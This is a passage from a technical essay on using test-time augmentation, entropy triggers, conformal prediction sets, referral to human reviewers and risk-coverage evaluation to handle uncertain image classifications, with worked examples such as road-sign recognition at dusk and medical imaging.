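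Disagreement alone performed less well. In *Test-Time Mixup Augmentation for Data and Class-Specific Uncertainty Estimation*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the entropy of the labels that different views received, which is zero when all views agree. They applied ordinary flips, rotations, shifts and zooms to 193 pictures of skin lesions. As they rejected the pictures with the most disagreement, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 96.1%, but it stopped rising after they had rejected about a third. The views of nearly every remaining picture agreed, so they could not use the score to find the remaining errors, of which there were roughly 5, calculated from the published figures.

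To fix this, Lee and colleagues blended each test picture with training pictures, which disturbs it much more. With half the pictures rejected, accuracy on the remaining skin lesions reached 100%. On 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, it reached 90.6% at the same point, compared with 86.0% for ordinary views and 95.6% for Monte Carlo dropout, which needs no altered pictures. Blending took 210 passes for each skin picture and 1,000 for each CIFAR-100 picture. Lee and colleagues reported the accuracy of a single pass but did not test rejecting pictures by single-pass confidence, so their results don't show that any of the extra passes were necessary.

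Disagreement can also come from covering parts of a picture. One system slides a square of random noise across the picture, classifies each covered version and returns the class with the most votes. Its confidence score is high when the winning class has a high average probability and that probability varies little with the position of the square. Suppose the winning class gets probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 at four positions, an average of 0.75. This picture gets a lower score than one with a probability of 0.75 at every position, because its probabilities vary more.

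The spread shows that the prediction depends on one part of the picture. This dependence is a fault if the part is the grass around a cow, but not if it is the line on a viceroy butterfly's hindwing. Both cases can produce the same four probabilities.

### Agreement between different networks

Two networks can also disagree with each other. In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) used two separately trained networks to outline polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, in each of 1,223 colonoscopy images. They measured how much the two outlines overlapped to detect failures, defined as cases where the first network's outline overlapped poorly with an expert's.

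For comparison, they ran the first network on the original image and eight altered copies, and counted how often it found no polyp at all. The table gives AUROCs for detecting failures, over all images and over the 1,046 in which both networks drew an outline:

| Warning sign | All images | Images with two outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a network of a different design | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| Roundness of the outline | 0.927 | 0.709 |
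| Number of empty results over nine views | 0.905 | 0.621 |

The figures for all images are high largely because many failures were easy to detect. In 177 of the 236 failures, the first network drew nothing although a polyp was present. Checking only for an empty result would have caught all 177 without a false alarm, for an AUROC of 0.875 from a single pass.

The second column is a fairer test, but it doesn't test disagreement between views, because a count of empty results can't show whether nine outlines differ in shape or position. Gupta and Singla also computed pixel-by-pixel disagreement and entropy over the views, and chose the count because it did best on the full set. One of the other measures might have done better on the harder images. Their study did not include single-pass confidence as a baseline.

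The study gives a reason to prefer a second network to more views of the same one. The second network's errors have a different origin, so it can disagree where the first repeats the same mistake. A second network of the same design, trained separately, had an AUROC of 0.923 over all images. A very different network did worse (0.863) when it started only from a box drawn around the first network's outline. Altered views resemble this last case because one network's biases affect every answer.

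### What is known about high-entropy inputs

None of these studies reports results for high-entropy inputs alone, although a system with a trigger has several views to compare only for those inputs. An AUROC over all inputs is a poor guide to how well disagreement finds errors among them. The hypothetical classifier from the section on triggers made 600 errors on 10,000 inputs, 400 of them among the 1,500 inputs that set off its trigger. AUROC compares every error with every correct prediction, which gives 5.64 million pairs here. Both inputs come from the triggered group in only 440,000 of these pairs, or 8%.

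In another 59% of the pairs, only the error fired the trigger, so entropy ranks the pair correctly by definition. Entropy would have an overall AUROC of 0.77 even if it ranked inputs at random within the triggered and untriggered groups. If disagreement raised the AUROC among triggered inputs from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall AUROC would rise by less than 0.02. Disagreement could therefore do worse than entropy in a comparison like the one by Kalita and Singh and still be the better score for triggered inputs.

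The test within margin groups comes closest to answering the question. Each group held 100 pictures and counted only if it contained at least five errors. Accurate networks make most of their errors at small margins, so many large-margin groups must have been excluded. The result of 0.515 on the three collections of ordinary photographs therefore mainly describes doubtful predictions, like those a trigger selects. It suggests that mild changes rarely separate right from wrong among these predictions either.

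The retinal scans weaken this inference, because the networks made errors on them at every margin and nearly all the groups would have counted. The published average also combines all the groups, so it could hide a useful signal that appears only at the smallest margins. Kalita and Singh kept the logits from every run, so they could calculate the result for the smallest margins without a new experiment.

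## What to do when re-scoring does not settle the case

The dusk photograph still had an entropy of 0.99 after re-scoring, well above the threshold of 0.70. The car can take another photograph, return a short list of possible speed limits, or leave the decision to the driver. It could also make more altered copies of the same photograph, but there is a mathematical limit to how much those can contribute.

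### Why altered copies add no information

Let Y be the limit on the sign and X the photograph. The mutual information between them is the amount by which seeing the photograph reduces uncertainty about the limit, on average:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy before anyone looks at the photograph, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains for an ideal observer who has seen it. If a program computes an altered copy X′ from X, the data-processing inequality states that

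I(Y; X′) ≤ I(Y; X)

This holds for any program that has no other access to the sign, even one that uses random numbers. The proof writes the information in both pictures together in two ways:

I(Y; X, X′) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; X′ | X) = I(Y; X′) + I(Y; X | X′)

Given X, the copy adds no information about the sign, so I(Y; X′ | X) is zero. The inequality follows because the last term can't be negative. The first equation also shows that the original and its copies together contain exactly as much information about the sign as the original alone.

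Suppose a road has equal numbers of 30 and 50 signs. At dusk, half the photographs are readable and the other half show the same grey smudge. The entropy over the two signs is ln 2, or 0.69, before any photograph is taken. A readable photograph reduces it to zero and a smudge leaves it at 0.69, so the average remaining entropy is 0.35 and the mutual information between photograph and sign is also 0.35. Brightening turns every smudge into the same brighter smudge, which adds no information about the sign. Suppose the car then takes a second photograph with its headlights on, which is readable 80% of the time, whether or not the first was. Both photographs are unreadable only 10% of the time, so the average remaining entropy falls to 0.07 and the mutual information rises to 0.62.

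Re-scoring can still help because the inequality limits an ideal observer, and real classifiers perform worse than one. If the digits are faint but present, brightening the image may let the classifier use them. An image-enhancement network can also add general information about what signs look like, but it adds none about this particular sign. If it turns a smudge into a crisp 50, the 50 is therefore a guess, even though it looks like evidence.

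A second photograph never reduces the total information, but it may not add any. If a branch hides the digits in the first photograph, the second can show them only if the camera or the branch has moved.

The system should also combine scores from new photographs differently from those of altered copies. If two photographs err independently and the three limits are equally common, it should multiply the probabilities for each class and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose the dusk photograph gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for 30, 50 and 80, and a photograph with headlights gives 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.16, 0.81 and 0.03, with an entropy of 0.57, so the system can answer 50. The plain average would have an entropy of 0.94, which is too high for the system to answer. Multiplying the scores of altered copies would be a mistake, because they are not independent evidence.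 Four copies that each gave 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would raise the probability of 30 from 0.50 to 0.87 without adding any information.

### Choosing the next photograph

An active system controls what its camera records next. Arbel and Ferrie (2000), in *Interactive Visual Dialog*, built one for a supermarket checkout without barcodes. A robot arm first moved a camera around each of 25 household products. At every position the system tried to recognise the product from the way its image moved between frames, and stored the entropy of the result in a map of how ambiguous the product looks from each side, called an entropy map.

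At the checkout, an operator sweeps a product past a fixed camera. The system multiplies the evidence from successive frames, as in the headlight example, and displays the most likely products, each from the angle where its entropy map is lowest. The operator finds the right product on the screen and copies the movement shown. This repeats until the entropy is low enough, generally after one or two rounds. In one run with a teddy bear, the system first ranked the wrong product highest, then identified the bear after the third sweep. When the operator had no guidance, the system needed several more steps because the bear was indistinguishable from a toy dinosaur at some angles.

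Asking the operator avoids a weakness of the multi-view method by Ozturk and colleagues, which chooses the next view from a predicted class that may be wrong. But an operator who has found the product on the screen could tap it, and then no further view would be needed. Entropy maps seem more useful for a robot that moves its own camera, a case Arbel and Ferrie studied earlier. But the robot would have no operator to pick the right map, so it would again have to rely on a predicted class that may be wrong.

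A system can also control lighting. *Closed-loop active object recognition with constrained illumination power* (2022) considers cases where light or radiation does damage, such as CT scans. Noom, Soloviev and colleagues simulated noisy pictures of MNIST digits and divided each picture into 49 patches. After each measurement, the system updated the probabilities of the ten digits and sent more light to the patches that best distinguished the digits that were still likely. If 3 and 8 were the main candidates, it would favour the left side, where an 8's loops are closed and a 3's are open. It stopped once one digit reached a probability of 98%.

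Over 1,000 simulated runs, this took an average of 3.22 measurements, about a quarter fewer than the 4.37 needed under constant, even light. The error rates were 2.7% and 3.6%, respectively. That difference could be chance, but both rates exceed the 2% that 98% confidence should allow. The system multiplied the evidence from the patches as if they were independent, and Noom and colleagues suggest that they were not. We do not yet know from these simulations how much a real scanner would save.

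Both systems need a model of what each possible object would look like under the next view. A robot can manage with less if it knows why the current picture is bad. *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View* (Hatfalvi, 2022), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this case with the example of a robot entering a dim room. If the robot mistakes underexposure for poor focus, it will refocus the camera without improving the picture. It needs to turn on a light instead, or slow down if the problem is motion blur.

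Hatfalvi therefore added over- and underexposed pictures to a collection of pictures with motion and focus blur, and trained a network to tell these defects apart. A second network predicted failures due to the direction of the light or the camera's angle. She combined the two networks for a robot that must decide which block it can take from a pile without disturbing the others, and reports that identifying these causes reduced the risk of failure.

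### Returning several possible answers

Sometimes no better photograph is available. The system can then return a set of classes instead of one, and conformal prediction is a way to choose the set so that it contains the right class with a stated probability, such as 95%. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a score that is high when a class fits the input badly. A simple one adds up the probabilities from the most probable class down to the class in question. The combined scores for the dusk photograph were 0.51 for 50, 0.35 for 30 and 0.14 for 80, so the scores are 0.51, 0.86 and 1.00.
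2. The designer computes the score of the correct class for each of n labelled examples that played no part in training.
3. The designer sorts these scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the permitted error rate. With 999 examples and α = 0.05, it is the 950th smallest.
4. For a new input, the system returns every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

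If the threshold is 0.96, the dusk photograph gets the set {50, 30} and the daylight photograph gets {30}. The guarantee uses the same ranking argument as the no-flip certificate and also requires the new photograph to come from the same source as the examples. The car can use the set {50, 30} without knowing which limit is right, because driving at 30 is legal under either limit.

A set that contains half the classes is no use to anyone, so the aim is to keep the sets small. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* tested whether re-scoring helps. The study used a ResNet-50 network, twelve kinds of change, and a learned weight for each. On ImageNet, the researchers fitted the weights on 5,000 labelled pictures and set the threshold on 20,000 others. Using the same pictures for both steps could have broken the guarantee, because the weights would then suit the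 examples better than new inputs. The table gives the average number of classes in a set, first from a single pass and then with learned weights:

| Stated coverage | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | iNaturalist (10,000 species) | CUB-Birds (200 species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37.8 → 31.2 | 61.4 → 53.2 | 15.3 → 14.0 |
| 95% | 5.6 → 4.9 | 8.0 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| 90% | 2.5 → 2.3 | 2.9 → 2.6 | 2.0 → 1.9 |

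The sets kept their stated coverage and were about 10% smaller on average. The gain was least certain on birds, where only 2,827 labelled pictures were available for both steps. A plain average that used only a slight crop and a mirror image reduced the ImageNet sets at 99% coverage to 31.7 classes, so much of the improvement needed neither learned weights nor twelve changes.

Re-scoring made the sets smaller mostly without correcting any answers. Only 3% of the sets that shrank were for pictures whose top class changed from wrong to right. More often, the right class moved up from a low position, in some cases from about 200th to 100th, so the set had to include fewer wrong classes to reach it. Accuracy and the confidence of the top class do not capture this effect. The effect is also strongest for the classes with the largest sets, which suggests that it would occur for triggered inputs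 too, although the study re-scored every input.

Prediction sets have three limitations. A person can do little with a set of 31 classes, and the study cites earlier experiments in which large sets made people's decisions worse. The coverage guarantee also fails when the data change. On four kinds of damaged picture, re-scoring still gave smaller sets than a single pass with no loss of coverage, but the guarantee does not cover this result. Finally, the stated coverage is an average over all inputs. If 15% of inputs trigger re-scoring, a system could reach 95% overall with 97% coverage on the confident inputs and only 84% on the triggered ones. Setting a separate threshold on triggered examples restores the guarantee for that group.

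### Referring unclear cases to a person

A hospital may prefer to have a doctor look at the unclear cases. How well this works depends on how many errors the referred cases contain and how many cases the doctor has to check. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, from April 2026, measured both for a network that marks each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. The network scored six views of each photograph: the original, two mirror images and three rotations. Each pixel's uncertainty, u, was the variance of its six probabilities.

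The study compared three rules for referring pixels. One used a fixed threshold for u, and another referred the most uncertain quarter of each image. The third used the score

s = u × (1 − c), with c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the average probability that the pixel is a vessel. If two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05, one with p = 0.52 scores 0.048 and one with p = 0.92 scores 0.008, so the rule refers the borderline pixel first. These are the results on 20 test images, with the last column calculated from the others:

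| Rule | Pixels referred | Error rate on the rest | Share of all errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.40% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold | 13.2% | 2.87% | 61% |
| Uncertainty and closeness to 0.5 | 12.1% | 2.88% | 60% |
| Most uncertain quarter | 25.0% | 1.31% | 85% |

The study concludes that the choice of referral rule matters greatly, because the last rule cut the error rate by 79.5%. But that rule also referred about twice as many pixels as the fixed threshold, 25% rather than 13%. The text says the fixed threshold achieved only a third as much with the same uncertainty scores, but the study's own results show a cut of 55.1%, and the lower figure is for Monte Carlo dropout. For these six views, the three rules seem to differ mainly in how many pixels they refer, and referring more brings diminishing returns. About 30% of the pixels referred by the fixed threshold were wrong,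 compared with only about 13% of the extra pixels referred by the last rule.

Variance across views detected wrong pixels with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for dropout, which needed 30 passes. Temperature scaling did not change the ranking. The study gave the single pass an AUROC of 0.5 by treating it as having no uncertainty, although its probabilities would have provided a score without extra computation. The study therefore doesn't show whether the extra views improved the referrals. It also acknowledges that nobody can sensibly review thousands of scattered pixels.

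Referring whole findings is more practical. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarised a journal article on a network that looks for four conditions in chest X-rays. If the entropy for a condition exceeds a limit, the network gives no answer and leaves that condition to a radiologist. When it answered 70% of the time, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the condition) rose by 0.07 to 0.09 on one collection of X-rays, and its balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. These figures imply that the error fell from about 0.27 to about 0.19, so the answers it did give were still far from reliable.

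The article appears to have grown out of a preprint with the same method, network design and test collections. That preprint, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025), reports less consistent results. AUROC measures how well the network separates patients with a condition from those without it. Rejecting high-entropy cases raised AUROC in eight of twelve combinations of condition and collection and lowered it in four. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for oedema on one collection. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) on another, AUROC fell from 73.3% to 68.0% even though the network had rejected 43% of the cases.

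Rejecting uncertain cases can lower the AUROC of the cases that remain. Suppose two patients with the condition score 0.55 and 0.05, and two without it score 0.45 and 0.10. The AUROC is 0.5, because the first patient with the condition outranks both patients without it and the second outranks neither. Rejecting the two scores near 0.5 leaves a confident miss at 0.05 and a patient without the condition at 0.10, so the AUROC drops to zero.

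The rejection rate was also hard to control. Aperstein and colleagues aimed by default to reject at most 25% of cases, but the actual rates ranged from 0.9% to 45.7%, depending on the condition and collection. They report that rejection raised the average AUROC over the four conditions from 0.79 to 0.83, but the four figures they list average 0.80.

The results of referral vary widely in other medical studies. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, the model withheld 18 of 1,000 answers, 12 of which were wrong. Reviewing 18 cases takes little work and would catch about a third of the errors, but the model gave the other 22 wrong answers with confidence. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* used entropy to defer breast cancer cases classified from molecular data. Accuracy was 78.7% on all cases, 88.6%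 on the most certain 70% and 93.9% on the most certain half. Doctors would have had to take between 30% and 50% of the cases to bring the model's error rate on the rest below 10%.

A model can also learn when to abstain. *AdURA-Net* (2026) trains a chest X-ray network to do this. The network's confident answers were right 95.28% of the time, but it recognised only 46.75% of the cases the dataset listed as uncertain. *DEGRE* trains a small extra network to reject cases based on an ensemble's confidence and its members' disagreement. Across twelve medical datasets, DEGRE's error rate, averaged over all possible rejection rates, was 68.2% lower than a standard ensemble's.

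Referral can fail altogether if a model is more uncertain when it is right than when it is wrong. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, found this pattern in the models they tested, particularly for rarer conditions. Averages over all conditions hid the problem. A hospital that referred uncertain cases from such a model would send doctors patients the model had classified correctly and miss those it had misclassified.

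### Choosing by cost and by cause

Referral pays when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review. If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, it should refer the case when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

where the cost of a review includes the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose an error costs 40 and a review costs 12. The system should then refer cases with p below 0.70. This only works if p is calibrated. In the earlier example, triggered inputs had a mean confidence of 0.62 after re-scoring, but 76.7% of the answers were right. A typical case would go to a reviewer although answering it would have been cheaper.

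The formula assumes that the reviewer can do better than the classifier, which depends on why the case is unclear. The data-processing inequality applies to people as well. If the digits are a grey smudge, a person who receives the same photograph can only guess. A radiologist is often in a better position because the patient's history and earlier scans contain information that the image lacks. The main possibilities are these:

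| Why the case is unclear | What may settle it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph lost the detail, but the object is still there | A new photograph with different light, angle or focus | Time, movement, and sometimes radiation |
| People can read the photograph, but the classifier can't | A person | Staff time and delay |
| The photograph rules out most classes but not all | A set of answers | Labelled examples, and a user who can act on several answers |
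| Informed people disagree about the right answer | Nothing; the system can report the share of people likely to choose each one | A person or program further on has to accept an answer without a single label |

The designer can find out which row applies by extending the audit of altered pictures to photographs that stayed unclear after re-scoring. If most labellers agree on a label, referral will work, and these photographs are also good for retraining the classifier. If most choose "cannot tell", the designer should spend the money on a better camera position or a lamp instead of on reviewers.

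A system can also try the options in sequence, starting with the one that takes the least time or does the least harm. For a car, that is usually the next video frame, which arrives in a fraction of a second and shows the sign from closer up. If the sign has passed and the set is still {50, 30}, the car can keep to 30. With a scanner, every new image exposes the patient to more radiation, so a radiologist's second reading of the existing scan may do less harm.

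## How to test the procedure on a given classifier

A designer can't predict from published results whether re-scoring will help a particular classifier, because the same kinds of change raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others. The designer has to run a test on labelled inputs like those the system will meet, in this order:

1. Divide the labelled inputs into three sets. All photographs of one sign, or all scans of one patient, go into the same set, so that no set contains near-copies of inputs in another.
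2. On the first set, choose the changes, their strengths, the number of altered copies, the combination rule and the threshold. The label audit belongs to this step.
3. Write these settings down and stop adjusting them.
4. Run the finished procedure on the second set and fit the temperatures, one for triggered inputs and one for the rest. Fit another for the plain single pass, which will serve as a comparison.
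5. Run everything once on the third set.

The designer should report results for the triggered inputs as well as for all inputs. In the invented example with 10,000 inputs, re-scoring led to 50 fewer errors, which lowered the error rate from 26.7% to 23.3% on the 1,500 triggered inputs and from 6.0% to 5.5% overall. The first change is the effect on the inputs that were re-scored, and the second is the effect a user of the whole system would notice.

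When labels are scarce, one labelled set can serve for both calibration and testing. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, split their test set randomly in half, fitted a temperature on each half and measured the results on the other. They averaged over five such splits to reduce the effect of chance. Every input is then used for testing, with a temperature fitted on the half that doesn't contain it.

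In the final run, it is worth scoring every view of every input, including inputs that don't fire the trigger, and saving the logits. The designer can then work out most of the comparisons below without running the classifier again. For 10,000 inputs with eight altered copies each, the scoring takes 90,000 passes.

The numerical precision of the saved logits can greatly affect the test's result. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured how well maximum softmax probability separated right predictions from wrong ones for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32 bits and 0.693 with 16 bits. At low precision the computer rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so those predictions tie. Averaging over several views would break some of the ties, so re-scoring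 could appear to add information when it had only undone the rounding.

### What to compare it with

A lower error rate than before is not enough, because something cheaper might have lowered it as much. Each comparison can rule out a different objection:

| Compare re-scoring with | Objection it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A single pass | Re-scoring changed only the confidence, not the number of errors |
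| A single pass with temperature scaling | Temperature scaling would have improved calibration as much, at no extra cost |
| Re-scoring the same number of inputs, chosen at random | The trigger does not find the inputs that benefit |
| Re-scoring every input | The trigger leaves out inputs that would have benefited |
| A larger network or a small ensemble with the same compute | The extra passes would do more good elsewhere |

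The random comparison doesn't require a separate run. Re-scoring a random 15% of inputs will produce, on average, 15% of the helpful flips and 15% of the harmful flips that re-scoring every input produces. For the invented classifier, suppose re-scoring the 8,500 untriggered inputs would add 30 helpful and 83 harmful flips to the 120 and 70 from the triggered inputs. Re-scoring everything would then give 150 helpful and 153 harmful flips, a net loss of 3. Re-scoring a random 1,500 inputs would give about 23 of each, for a net change of about zero. The trigger's net gain of 50 is clearly better than both.

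When comparing probabilities, the designer has to fit a temperature for every method, not only for the single pass. Ashukha and colleagues found that altered views improved the accuracy of ensembles on ImageNet but worsened their log-likelihood, the average of ln p for the correct class. Once each method had its own temperature, altered views improved the log-likelihood of ensembles of ten or more networks. It had worsened before because the views were random crops that sometimes kept only a small part of the picture. Milder crops did not harm calibration, but severe ones could give better final results after temperature scaling.

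They also advise against ranking methods by ECE, because it is a biased estimate of the true calibration error and the bias may differ between methods. A refined version of ECE ranked the same methods differently depending on the number of bins.

### Spending the same compute on other networks

An ensemble is the hardest of these comparisons to beat. Ashukha and colleagues trained up to 128 networks of each kind, which let them compare ten passes through one network with one pass through each of ten. The figures are error rates:

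| Network and pictures | Single pass | One network, ten altered views | Ten networks, one pass each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.86% | 21.60% | 20.90% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 25.44% | 23.92% | 20.79% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5.83% | 5.35% | 4.57% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.69% | 4.23% | 3.63% |

The ensemble did better than altered views in every comparison. On ImageNet, altered views achieved about three quarters of the ensemble's gain, and the researchers call test-time augmentation a surprisingly strong baseline. On the small CIFAR pictures, altered views achieved only a third to two fifths of the gain. The researchers suggest that small pictures leave less room for varied crops. Ten networks also take ten times as much training and storage, and training them may not be possible for someone who has to use an existing classifier.

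The two methods can share the same passes if each network in the ensemble scores a different altered view. This lowered the error rate of the ten networks on ImageNet from 20.90% to 20.16%, but raised it for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 4.57% to 4.73%.

These experiments re-scored every picture. A system with a trigger re-scores only the uncertain inputs, so it uses fewer passes, an average of 2.2 per input for the invented classifier. The comparable alternatives are therefore two networks that both score every input, or a single network that needs about 2.2 times the computation. A more direct test keeps the trigger and sends the 1,500 uncertain inputs to eight other networks instead of making eight altered copies of each. Both versions then use the same number of passes, so any difference in errors comes from the choice between altered copies and other networks.

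Counting passes can understate the running time, since Kalita and Singh's seven passes took up to 15 times as long as one. The slowdown was greatest on the compact MobileNetV2, presumably because making the copies takes a larger share of the total time when the network is fast. A designer whose classifier must meet a time limit should match the methods by running time on the actual hardware.

### Whether the gain could be chance

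The 120 helpful flips and 70 harmful ones could differ by luck. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same inputs, looks only at these 190 inputs, because on all the others both versions were right or both were wrong. If re-scoring made no real difference to accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to help or harm, like the toss of a coin. With b helpful and c harmful flips, the statistic is

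(b − c)² / (b + c) = 50² / 190 = 13.2

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests and above 13.2 in about 3 of 10,000, so the designer can be confident that re-scoring reduced errors on inputs of this kind.

On a test set a tenth the size, the same rates would give 12 helpful flips and 7 harmful ones. The statistic would then be 5² / 19 = 1.3, too small to show whether the procedure helps or harms. With so few flips, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is more accurate, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 36% of the time. At these rates, a designer needs about 6,000 test inputs for an 80% chance of a statistic above 3.84.

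For this purpose, the designer needs to label only the inputs whose predicted class changed, perhaps a few hundred of those 6,000, because only they can be helpful or harmful flips. Inputs below the threshold keep their first prediction, and so do many triggered ones. The people who label the changed inputs should not know which version gave which answer. Estimating the error rate itself still requires labels for a random sample of all inputs.

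If some errors do more harm than others, the designer should weight each flip by the harm it causes or prevents. Suppose a harmful flip causes 1.5 times as much harm as a helpful flip prevents. The net benefit is then 120 − 1.5 × 70 = 15 units. Chance variation in this total is about √(120 + 1.5² × 70), or 17 units, so the true benefit could easily be zero, even though the reduction in the number of errors is well established.

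### Risk-coverage curves

A system that refers doubtful cases to a person needs a test of its remaining answers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

risk = Σᵢ ℓᵢ aᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if the system answers input i and 0 if it refers it, and ℓᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that a plain count of errors is often misleading when some classes are rare. In that case, the designer can set ℓᵢ to the severity of each error.

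Referring more cases, most doubtful first, traces out the risk-coverage curve. These are invented results for the classifier with 10,000 inputs:

| Inputs referred | Coverage | Risk, single pass | Risk, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 600 / 10,000 = 6.0% | 550 / 10,000 = 5.5% |
| 500 | 95% | 420 / 9,500 = 4.4% | 380 / 9,500 = 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 290 / 9,000 = 3.2% | 270 / 9,000 = 3.0% |
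| 1,500 | 85% | 200 / 8,500 = 2.4% | 200 / 8,500 = 2.4% |

If the hospital or carmaker can accept a risk of 4.0%, re-scoring achieves it with 500 referrals, while a single pass would need about 680. The designer can weigh those roughly 180 fewer reviews against 12,000 extra passes. The last row is the same for both methods because a person reviews every triggered input, so an organisation that plans to review them all gains nothing from re-scoring them first.

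### Comparing systems that make different errors

AUROC can be a misleading way to compare two systems that make different errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the invented classifier's score only separates triggered inputs from the rest and ranks inputs at random within each group. Before re-scoring, its AUROC is 0.775. Re-scoring then removes 50 errors, all from the triggered group, where they were easy to flag. The AUROC falls to 0.757 even though the system now makes fewer errors.

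A method that makes a classifier less accurate may raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve, which depends on both accuracy and ranking, with lower values better. Using this measure reversed one published result. ConfidNet, an extra network trained to predict whether a classifier is right, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the averaged confidence from Monte Carlo dropout. But the classifier with dropout made fewer errors, and its area was lower on both CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0053) and CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073).

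Two years later, some of the same researchers pointed out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that this measure gives too much weight to errors at very high confidence. If the most confident of 10,000 predictions is wrong, the risk is 100% when the system answers only that input, 50% when it answers two, and so on. That error adds about 14 times as much to the area as one in the middle of the ranking. In a test on CIFAR-10, the classifier made 446 errors, but a few confident ones were enough to make the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking score better. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabeled.

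The remedy was to divide the number of undetected errors by all inputs instead of by the answered ones. For a classifier with accuracy a, the area under the new curve is

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

This measure is the share of inputs that get a wrong answer without a warning, averaged over all levels of coverage. The most confident error now counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking. Re-scoring lowers the value for the invented classifier from 0.0145 to 0.0141, as it should. In practice, the choice of measure changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

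### How simple scores have fared

Jaeger and colleagues used their measure to compare confidence scores from four research fields, which had rarely been tested against one another. They used six datasets, including wildlife camera photographs and tissue slides. They also tested the scores on damaged pictures, unfamiliar kinds of known classes (such as a new breed of ape) and entirely new classes. No published method beat maximum softmax probability across this range, although some did better on new classes.

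Entropy had no general advantage over maximum softmax probability either. On the wildlife photographs, for example, the areas for a convolutional network were 0.0627 and 0.0623. A designer should therefore try maximum softmax probability as the trigger too, and keep entropy only if it selects more of the inputs that benefit from re-scoring. The study did not include test-time augmentation, so it provides evidence only about the trigger and the single-pass baseline.

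Kalita and Singh's comparison does include scores from several views. On the frozen convolutional networks, the area under the original risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.055 for maximum softmax probability, 0.071 for Kalita and Singh's consistency score and 0.115 for label stability. AUROC gave the same ranking. Temperature scaling changed neither measure at three decimal places, so the two single-pass baselines were equally good at finding errors.

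Their test is also a useful model for a designer. They drew 1,000 pictures for calibration and a separate 1,000 for evaluation, and fixed the range of settings to try before looking at the test results. They also wrote down five predictions before the experiments on attacked and unfamiliar pictures. One was that no score based on several views would beat maximum softmax probability on undamaged pictures, but averaged confidence did beat it on one group of networks. When judging whether a result could be due to chance, they treated each combination of network and dataset as one observation, because three runs on overlapping pictures are not independent tests.

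The equal-compute figures are older and come only from convolutional networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found in 2025 that some newer image classifiers are underconfident before any averaging, so the comparison with an ensemble may turn out differently on them.

### Signs of failure in use

Once the system is running, a change in the trigger rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor. If the usual rate is 15%, the number of triggers in a batch of 1,000 independent inputs will fall between about 128 and 172 in 95% of batches. A batch with 200 is very unlikely unless the inputs have changed. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of plants, which look very different after rain than after a drought. A plant classifier set up in a dry summer might therefore show such a jump in its first wet week. The normal range is wider for consecutive video frames because they are not independent. The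 operator should also track each camera separately, because the overall rate can stay at 15% when one camera rises to 25% and another falls to 5%.

When entropy falls but errors do not, the problem is harder to notice because it looks like success. To detect it, the operator labels a sample of triggered inputs at regular intervals. Suppose re-scoring lowers the average entropy of 300 such inputs from 0.95 to 0.60 but reduces the number of errors only from 80 to 79. Suppose also that 130 of the inputs drop below the threshold, so the system now answers them itself, and 26 of those answers are wrong. That is an error rate of 20%, compared with 2.4% for inputs that never triggered re-scoring. Re-scoring has removed the warning from those 26 wrong answers, so the system would be safer if it referred every triggered input.

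Harmful flips can also be concentrated in one class even when re-scoring reduces the total number of errors. Suppose 42 of the 70 harmful flips, but only 15 of the 120 helpful ones, were on signs that the first pass had read as 80. For those signs McNemar's statistic is 27² / 57 = 12.8, this time in favour of keeping the first answer. If the system didn't re-score them, it would remove 77 errors instead of 50.

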